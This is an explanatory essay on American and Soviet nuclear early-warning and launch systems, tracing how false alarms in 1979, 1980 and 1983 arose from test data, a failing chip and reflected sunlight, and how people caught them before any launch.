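# Automated nuclear warning and retaliation systems, and whether a narrow machine can end civilization

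## How a warning signal becomes a launch decision

A nuclear early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect a missile attack and report it. A nuclear retaliation system carries the order to strike back and, in some designs, can also trigger the launch. The United States and the Soviet Union built both during the Cold War, once each had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. The United States finished its first radar network for detecting ballistic missiles in 1961 and added infrared satellites in the 1970s, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Successors to both are in use today.

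Automated nuclear warning and retaliation systems are narrow, meaning that each works in only one domain, however well or badly. Software that recognises the heat of a rocket engine, for example, can do nothing else. Narrowness is separate from autonomy, which is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step, and from the actuator, which is the part through which a system acts on the world. A thermostat is narrow and almost wholly autonomous, but it causes little concern because its actuator is a boiler. In nuclear retaliation systems, the actuator is a force of nuclear missiles and the links that launch them.

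Many people consider narrow AI safe. We examine whether narrowness limits the harm a machine can cause when it is connected to nuclear weapons, or whether other safeguards have limited it so far, such as the people who stand between the machine and the missiles. The obvious way for a small error to become an enormous one is through a false alarm, a report of attack when none is under way, so we begin with the path an alarm takes.

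A warning leads to a launch in four steps: sensors detect something, officers assess it, a leader decides, and crews act on the order. In the United States, machines do the sensing and much of the initial sorting, and they carry nearly all the messages. People do the rest. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to drawing this process as a straight line to launch, because leaders can go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing their options, and can decide to do nothing. This is surely right for a crisis that lasts days, but one that lasts half an hour leaves little time for going back and forth.

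The details below are American because the American system is by far the best documented, but procedures differ in other countries. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner note in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025) that the United States and Russia each tie a vast network to a single decision-maker, while India and Pakistan place their weapons under collective authorities.

### Satellites, then radars

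A ballistic missile is easiest to detect at the start of its flight, when infrared sensors in orbit can pick out the hot plume from its engines. The current American satellites form the Space-Based Infrared System, which the military began deploying in 2011 and is preparing to replace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the report of an inquiry by US senators Hart and Goldwater, explains that the warning system compares each heat signature with signatures from earlier launches.

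Detection is almost immediate. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, ground stations then process the satellite data and send it simultaneously to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command; Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

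Once its engines burn out, the missile coasts and no longer has a plume to detect. Ground radars can then track it as a solid object and estimate where it came from and where it will land. The main American warning radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. Their range is about 3,000 miles, so an intercontinental missile comes within range roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast comes within range sooner.

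Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellite and radar, should detect an attack before anyone treats it as real. The two rely on different physics, so a harmless event that causes a false alarm in one will seldom do so in the other. Glare from the sun can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not return a radar echo along a missile's path. An old rocket body falling out of orbit may look like a warhead on radar, but it has no burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect.

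Dual phenomenology guards against sensor errors, but faults can also arise in the computers that combine the sensor data and pass it on. The rule binds the analysts who assess an attack, but the president does not have to wait for radar confirmation, which takes time. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before any radar data arrives.

### Assessment, and the ladder an alarm climbs

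Much of what is publicly known about assessment comes from a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises it. The instruction divides warning into detection (picking an event out of background noise such as the aurora), discrimination (working out whether the event threatens anyone), and notification of the command centres. Strategic Command accepted that it could adjust the rate of anomalous reports in all three but never eliminate them.

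Engineers have to set a threshold for how bright a signal must be before a sensor reports it. A low threshold detects faint missile plumes but also picks up more sunlight, while a very high one may miss a real missile. Better sensors reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it, and Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing problem. A similar tension exists across the whole nuclear force, which the political scientists Peter Stein and Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident, without authority or by mistake. Measures that help meet one of these requirements tend to make the other harder to meet.

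The right threshold for a warning depends on what people will do with it. Commanders in a war zone face short-range missiles that arrive within minutes, so they have chosen speed and accept more false reports. That is reasonable if the usual response is to take cover. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this requirement is close to delusional, since information in a real crisis usually arrives degraded. He also notes that an operator of the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or war. The safeguard against accidental reports is therefore weakest when people are most ready to believe them.

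Once the data are sorted, analysts weigh them against the state of the world, because a report of a massive attack means something different in a quiet week than in the middle of a war. If the data suggest a threat or are merely ambiguous, the command posts begin to confer. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference, each more serious than the last.

The missile display conference is the lowest level. Duty officers at the command posts compare what their screens show, and the conference ends when the commander of NORAD judges whether there is a threat to North America. If the commander thinks there may be, a threat assessment conference follows, which brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its participants can also direct early steps to help forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off, so some of the military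 response begins while officers are still trying to find out whether anything has happened. The highest level is the missile attack conference, which includes the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever convened one, though false alarms had led to threat assessment conferences.

The names have changed since, to National Event and National Threat conferences in the 2011 instruction, but escalation still runs from the bottom up. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described it to Knight-Boyle in similar terms. He and another former official also told her that the pace depends on the time available. Faced with signs of a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring in the president immediately, skipping the intermediate steps where most of the unhurried checking happens.

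### From the president's decision to the launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A military officer stays near the president with a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. To give an order, the president first proves his identity with a code from a card kept on him or in the briefcase.

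The Pentagon command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle reports that this could take as little as a minute, and that launch crews would have the message seconds later. The crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Launching land-based missiles depends on a vote among two-officer crews, and a submarine launch reportedly needs four people. They all check that the order is genuine, but the procedure Knight-Boyle describes includes no step for them to check the warning that led to it.

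*Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, gives a launch time of about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. Knight-Boyle gives fifteen for submarines. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) stresses that nobody can reverse the decision once the missiles have been launched.

How long does this leave for thinking? In a separate brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and that of one from a submarine closer to the American coast at perhaps half as much. Waiting for radar confirmation uses up about ten minutes of the 30. Time must also remain at the other end for American missiles to get away. A 1975 study from the RAND research institute, among the declassified papers that the National Security Archive (2019) has published, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach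 high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Those two deductions leave 13 minutes:

30 − 10 − 7 = 13

The conferences, the search for the president, the briefing and the decision must all fit into these 13 minutes. For a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight, the same seven-minute allowance leaves eight minutes for everything else, including detection.

Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten minutes. Brown and Lewis quote a figure of at most twelve. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, calculates two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ mainly because analysts allow different amounts of time for ruling out a false alarm and for getting the missiles out of their silos. They agree on the physics of missile flight. All of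 these estimates are theoretical. According to Chambers and colleagues, American officers have identified every false missile warning so far before it led to a presidential decision about using nuclear weapons.

### Launching on warning or waiting for impact

This deadline exists only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. Launch on warning means launching a counterattack after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive. American officials often use "launch under attack" to mean much the same thing. Retaliation after impact means launching only after nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's own territory. A country that relies on it can wait out a doubtful alarm, because it will know within half an hour whether the warheads have arrived.

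Solid fuel made it possible to fire missiles on warning of an attack. The first American intercontinental missiles used liquid fuel and could take up to 15 minutes to launch, whereas the solid-fuelled Minuteman could be fired in seconds, according to the National Security Archive. Firing on warning was attractive because missile silos cannot move. By 1968, the historians of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, were describing it as the best military answer to Soviet submarines that might destroy the silos first. The option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

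Chambers and colleagues say that successive US administrations have kept the ability to launch on warning but made it policy not to rely on it. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so the United States could retaliate even after losing its silos. Chambers and colleagues would still keep the option, arguing that an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack. They acknowledge that a president deciding in a hurry may act on false or misleading information, or fail to act in time when acting would have helped. They consider a massive launch against no threat at all extremely unlikely, and worry more about misjudgement during a war, when sensors are damaged and intentions are unclear.

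Critics reply that even a very small chance of an irreversible mistake is too much when waiting is possible. Brown and Lewis propose that the president instruct the military to plan on delaying any retaliation for days. Defenders of the present arrangement answer that a president can already choose to wait. That is true on paper, but whether a president would feel free to wait depends on whether anyone will be left to give the order afterwards.

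### The fear of decapitation

A decapitation strike is an attack that aims to kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. The threat of one undermines the case for waiting, because surviving submarines are of little use if nobody with authority can reach them. The Carnegie Endowment judges that if the president died before acting, it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. A president who expects to be killed within minutes therefore has a reason to decide before then, even if the evidence is still poor.

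Brown and Lewis describe how, as arsenals expanded, planners worried less that a surprise attack could destroy all the weapons and more that it could kill the few people able to order their use. The United States built command bunkers at Raven Rock and Mount Weather, put a command post in the air and had the nuclear football accompany the president everywhere. Soviet leaders, who were even more worried, dug a command post into granite in the Urals and built Perimeter, a system for transmitting the launch order even after an American strike.

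Bunkers and aircraft protect the leader. A state that doubts they will suffice can try to speed up assessment and decision so that the order goes out before the warheads arrive, but this leaves less time to catch false alarms. Or it can arrange for retaliation to go ahead without the leader. Once someone has switched on an automatic system, it can launch with no further human act, while a semi-automatic system still requires a person to do something first. With either kind, a leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway can wait out an uncertain warning. The drawback is that, with the leader gone, there may be only a handful of officers left to stop a launch based on a false reading in a semi-automatic system, and nobody in an automatic one.

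## American false alarms in the investigation reports

American warning equipment raised false alarms before the first radar network was complete. In October 1960, a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The moon's distance is about 80 times the radar's normal range. Officers soon recognised the mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

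On 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida, but nothing exploded. A test tape simulating a launch from Cuba had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The episode remained almost unknown until the political scientist Scott Sagan described it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

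The record is much fuller for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Congress investigated them, and the government has since declassified many of the memos officials wrote at the time.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens in NORAD's command post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The computers automatically forwarded the warning to the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska and to the Pentagon's command centre. The most detailed official account is a report from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter. It survives as an attachment to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a cover note by William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A later summary by the National Security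 Archive gives 1,400 ballistic missiles. Both figures may be right, since Brown counted only missiles from submarines.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches or missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and its participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

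By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off from Andrews Air Force Base without Carter or Brown on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also reacted. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown's version is probably right. He had reason to sound reassuring, but it would have been very risky to deny to the president something that so many crew members would have known.

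The declassified files give a less certain account than the usual explanation, which Wright also repeats, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD was testing software on the 427M, the computer system that processed its warning data, when part of a simulated Soviet attack somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he could not tell whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. His officers had already seen the danger of running tests on the live system. They told Senator Hart that their request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of funds.

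Carter wrote on Brown's report that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the source notes in *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that nobody could tell from the report what had happened.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also complained. He wrote to Carter on 14 November that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and objected that apparently nobody had told Carter or his defence secretary about it. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets could hardly be blamed for worrying. He noted that such alerts were not rare, and was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them.

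He had a point about complacency, because Brown had assured Carter that a repeat was no longer possible. Brown's reason was that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data had passed as real twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new West Coast radar, which was not yet in service, treated a simulated missile as real. The next day, during a test of the satellite system, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. Both times NORAD recognised the error at once and no forces moved. The error on 6 March was easier to recognise because everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test and was on an open voice line.

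### The faulty chip of June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 apparently came from a failing circuit, not from testing. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines between them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including fields for the number of missiles, which normally held zeros. A device called a multiplexer assembled them after NORAD's main computers had finished their analysis. In late May, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the multiplexer apparently began to fail, replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The fields it changed and the command posts that received the errors varied at random.

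A message that should have confirmed a working line could therefore announce 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles. Brown gave Carter the figures in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Date in 1980 | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate command centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none reported | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200 | none reported | none |
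| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

The display of 28 May lasted six seconds at SAC. Nobody acted on it, although NORAD began a technical investigation.

On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft, less than two minutes after the first display, and told them to start their engines. Then the screen cleared, and SAC had the crews shut down the engines but stay in their seats.

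Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen filled again, this time with 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the duty officer there opened a missile display conference, the lowest level of conference. Shortly afterwards, 220 more missiles appeared, all shown as having already landed, which people in the Pentagon could easily check.

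Air Force officers later told the senators' staff that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way of ending the incident and ensuring everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference itself sets forces moving. This one caused Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and the aircraft stayed in the air for several hours. Earlier in the incident, the president's command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off, where a senior watch officer held it, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski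 (1980) circulated two days later. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute after that.

NORAD's engineers then tried to reproduce the fault by running the system as it had been on 3 June, with an added program to catch any false message. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back, and the program failed to catch the false message. SAC's crews again ran to their bombers and started the engines. NORAD rejected the warning immediately. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time the officers did not convene a threat assessment conference. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

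SAC reacted to the false alarm on 6 June, three days after an identical one, because its duty officers had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. Even an officer who thought the screen was wrong had to sound the alarm. The first step of the military response was therefore close to automatic, although a person stood between the faulty circuit and the bombers. People at later steps used their judgement, as their instructions allowed.

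### Why NORAD could not see what it was sending

NORAD's screens stayed clear throughout because their data did not pass through the multiplexer. When SAC asked about the missiles, NORAD's officers could truthfully answer that they had detected none. But nothing in the command post displayed the messages leaving the mountain, so they had no way of knowing what SAC was looking at.

Raw sensor data exposed the error. The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare the two feeds on the same display and see that the hundreds of missiles in the feed from NORAD's computers were absent from the direct data.

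Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, could not have caught this fault by itself, because the fault arose after NORAD's computers had combined the sensor data. To catch it, officers elsewhere also needed to see the data before it was combined, and in 1980 they could see only some of it. The radars that tracked land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so when SAC's screen showed 2,020 of these missiles, its officers could check the warning only against satellite data.

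### What the engineers changed

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government for Congress, reviewed the repairs in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Together with Hart and Goldwater and the declassified memos, it gives a fairly complete list:

- NORAD opened a test centre in Colorado Springs, away from the mountain, at a cost of $16 million. Programmers no longer had to test software on the live system.
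- The line-check message received a new format, which reports the condition of the line and no longer carries missile numbers.
- New programs follow each message through its preparation and check that what comes out matches what went in.
- A new display in NORAD's command post shows what the other posts are receiving. Monitors on the outgoing lines set off audible and visual alarms whenever a warning message leaves the mountain, and NORAD's commander has to release every such message.
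- SAC's duty officers must, under most conditions, compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before they alert the crews.
- A permanent secure telephone link lets the command posts override a false computer warning by voice.

Most of these prevent false alarms from one particular cause. But the new rule for SAC, which cost almost nothing, would hold back the bomber alert whatever had gone wrong inside NORAD's computers.

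The investigators did not quite agree on what had failed. Engineers from Ford Aerospace blamed the chip, though four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. The GAO put more weight on the lack of checks on outgoing messages, which seems right to me as a matter of engineering, since cheap chips will always fail occasionally.

Some details also remain unexplained. NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, which surprised Carter enough that he marked it with an exclamation point. Changing zeros to 2s can produce counts of 200 or 2,020 missiles, but not the 6 or 9,000 in Brown's figures.

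Bowsher (1985), then head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had continued despite the repairs. NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980 and had resolved about half of them. The remaining differences weaken a safeguard that depends on comparing one display with another.

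### How close the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the June alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. They argued that senior civilians and officers control the many steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. In their account, people had recognized the machines' information as false and prevented anything irrevocable. Seven months later the GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Bowsher went further in 1985, testifying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

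The first two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. It takes much less to cause an international crisis than a nuclear launch, and the GAO also included the November 1979 alarm, which had led to an angry exchange with Moscow. But the GAO gave no argument for its phrase, and its report, which was mostly about how NORAD bought its computers, contained some errors. For instance, it listed a threat assessment conference on 6 June, but the White House memo written that day contradicts this. Bowsher did not explain which reactions he meant.

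Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, told a story in his 1996 memoir that casts more doubt on the senators' verdict. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

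The National Security Archive dated the alarm that reportedly woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to 9 November 1979. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which also points to that date. But the 9 November alarm came during the day in Washington, so it cannot have woken Brzezinski at that hour. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a call that Odom did take at four in the morning, on 3 October 1979. That alarm was for a single missile, and it came from a radar in Oregon that had detected an old rocket body. Odom told Brzezinski about it in a memo later that day.

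The night of 3 June 1980 fits far better because the alarm began at 2:26, the numbers jumped from the hundreds to the thousands, and the sensors contradicted them. Odom was also listening to the Pentagon's conference call that night and described it as ["eerie"](National Security Archive).

The story was published 16 years later and secondhand, so Gates or Brzezinski probably attributed the events of 1980 to the cause of the 1979 alarm.

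If that is right, Hart and Goldwater's verdict needs a qualification. Nobody prepared to launch a missile in June 1980, and the president did not have to make a decision. But his closest security adviser may have believed for several minutes that the attack was real, after the officers at the command posts had stopped believing it.

The timing of the alarms was also fairly lucky. On the evening of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands for troop training, and the computers first projected that one might land in an area that included Alaska. SAC changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft began rolling before the impact points turned out to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed during those few minutes, officers checking the satellite data would have found real launches.

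Journalists also asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### The alarms without an inquiry

Public investigations followed the false alarms that led to force movements and were reported in newspapers. Others became public only when archives released the files. Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* of seven false alarms since 1960, the latest in December 1976. Three months after that memo, a computer error at a radar site led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference, which Odom (1978) reported to Brzezinski the same day in *Daily Report Item*. The six-second display of 28 May 1980 did not become public for more than three decades.

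Officials also disagreed about how much outsiders should learn. After the June alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an independent commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone. Another White House memo, in the files of the Office of the Historian, opposed an outside study because it could open "debates we cannot win" about the vulnerability of the command system.

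There may be no records of the smallest faults to release. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but this was an estimate, because NORAD had kept no record of such incidents before June 1980.

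## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Soviet warning equipment also produced false alarms, but no parliament investigated them. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found almost no documents about them. Most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

The most famous alarm came on 26 September 1983. Computers at a satellite control centre near Moscow reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the report was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) repeats the popular account that his quick thinking averted a nuclear war. Petrov was right about the alarm, and saying so took nerve. Whether a war would have followed if he had judged the attack real depends on how warnings were handled after he passed them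 on.

### How the Oko satellites worked

American warning satellites look down at the Earth, so they have to pick out a rocket plume against sunlit cloud, snow and sea. The first Soviet system, Oko ("eye"), avoided this by looking at the edge of the Earth, where a missile climbing from the American prairie would appear as a bright point against black space.

This required a very elongated orbit. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives a low point of about 600 kilometres and a high point of about 39,700, with two orbits a day. A satellite slows as it climbs, so each one moved slowly near the top of its orbit. It had the right grazing view of the missile fields for about six hours a day, so four satellites could watch them continuously. The full design had nine, so that several would usually watch the same fields and sunlight would be unlikely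 to blind them all at once. Seven were working in September 1983.

The grazing view also reduced glare from the Earth. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that the sensors had filters for a narrow infrared band, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, in which hot rocket exhaust glows strongly. The exhaust is mostly water vapour and carbon dioxide, and the same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight in these bands, so the Earth looks fairly dark. At a grazing angle, sunlight reflected from low cloud or snow crosses a long stretch of air and fades further.

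The missile's own light fades too, so a satellite could not detect the missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres if the sensor used the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 kilometres with the longer one. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to have fewer false alarms.

The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a closed military site about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Computers there compared each signal with the background noise, classified it as a launch or as nothing, and attached a reliability rating. They also graded the threat, from a single target to a massive launch. Operators could also view the satellite pictures on separate screens.

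Oko had a poor record by then. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 had destroyed themselves in this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military had formally accepted the system for service in December 1982, but its satellites and software continued to have problems.

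### How sunlight looked like five missiles

The grazing view relied on clouds scattering sunlight in every direction, so little of it reached the satellite. Forden and colleagues think this went wrong on 26 September for two reasons. It was close to the autumn equinox, and the sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had lined up so that clouds could act as mirrors, sending many times more light than usual towards the sensor. The clouds were also high, above much of the air that should have absorbed the light. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer registered one launch after another.

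Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, because they had to assume high clouds over Malmstrom. It fits the official commission's finding, which reportedly blamed the software for mishandling the signal in difficult lighting. Forden adds in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service, in which case the programmers would have had no earlier example to learn from.

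A failing chip had caused the false alarms at American command posts in 1980, but no part of Oko had broken. The crew at Serpukhov-15 checked the equipment and software during the alarm and found no malfunction, presumably because the program was working as written. Its designers had assumed ordinary sunlight, and no self-test could have revealed that mistake.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving Oko's programs and regularly took 12-hour shifts at the control centre to stay familiar with the system. He described the night to David Hoffman in The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999).

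Just after midnight the alarms went off and a red panel flashed the word "Start". The computer had registered a single launch. Petrov recalled that he and his crew were in shock for 15 seconds. The count then rose until the system showed five incoming Minuteman missiles. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) adds that the console displayed a "3", the highest reliability rating.

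Petrov had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and he had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Another officer was shouting at him to stay calm and do his job. Less than five minutes after the first alarm, Petrov reported that it was false, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50/50.

Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was the small number of missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he told Hoffman that when people start a war "they don't start it with only five missiles". This reasoning was sensible, but the number of false launches depended on how many clouds happened to reflect sunlight. Forden points out that if the glare had produced hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles. A real attack could also begin with a few missiles to blind radars before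 the main strike.

Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was probably his distrust of the system, which he knew as an insider and called "raw". Chatham House reports that even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because he did not believe the system could technically produce one in those conditions.

Petrov also mentioned that Soviet radars had detected nothing, but this should have been weak evidence at the time. Forden and colleagues estimate that the satellites could give about 30 minutes of warning and the radars about 15, so a real missile would have stayed below the radar horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radars would have detected nothing whether or not the attack was real. They became useful only later, when the supposed missiles failed to appear on radar.

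Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported anything. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors, and Forden also says he refused to pass on the alert. But Petrov told Hoffman that the system had already automatically alerted the General Staff, the military's top command body. He said it normally held back an alert for a single launch but not for a salvo. Podvig also thinks the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov's assessment followed it. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from the high command and could only tell them not to believe it.

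Other details are less certain. Chatham House says that Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the first, which is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on the exact position of one satellite. Chatham House also says that poor weather kept him from confirming the launches visually, whereas Podvig says only that the operators' pictures did not show a launch.

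PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian article, collects contradictions in Petrov's interviews. In some he said his orders forbade him to use what the screen operators saw, but in others he said their failure to see a launch helped him decide. He also described a red button under a sealed cap, with no wires attached. Vasily Lata, a retired general who corresponded with the article's author, says no such button existed. The article also calls the Western story propaganda, but these contradictions are far from enough to support that claim.

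Petrov's reasons, his estimate of the odds and most of the minute-by-minute story come from interviews he gave after the incident became public in the 1990s. Other people have confirmed the alarm itself. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, was the first to disclose it, and a high-level commission had reported on it to the defence minister.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Then investigators demanded to know why he had not kept a written record during the alarm, and he came to believe that they wanted a scapegoat. He told Hoffman that he was neither punished nor rewarded, but in a later BBC interview, which Sweeney cites, he mentioned a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He thought a medal was impossible because honouring him would have meant blaming the system's eminent designers.

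Engineers rewrote the program that filtered out reflected sunlight. In 1984 the Soviet Union also stationed a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields continuously from a second position. Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered this orbital position in 1981 and hoped to start using it in 1982, before the false alarm. Forden and colleagues suggest that the satellite was a response to the alarm, but the alarm may only have sped up an existing plan.

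### From satellite signal to launch order

Serpukhov-15 was the lowest of four command centres. Above it were the command post of the early-warning army, then that of the Air Defence Forces, then the central command post of the General Staff. Each could assess the alarm using data from radars as well as satellites.

If the General Staff took an alarm seriously, its duty officer would set up a conference call with the country's leaders, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could agree to issue a "preliminary command", which connected the links needed to send a launch order. These links were disconnected in peacetime. Launching still required a separate order, with codes that the crews could check.

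That second order was reportedly locked. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the supreme commander could issue a launch order only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. If satellites detected the launches, radars first had to confirm the attack. Radar data alone could also be enough, under stricter criteria. This makes dual phenomenology a physical condition for launching, which it is not in the United States.

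The lock had an override to allow for a first strike. Officers at the central command post could generate the signal by hand if the supreme commander and the defence minister both ordered it. The lock could therefore stop a computer or one leader acting alone, but it could not stop the two leaders if they both believed a false alarm.

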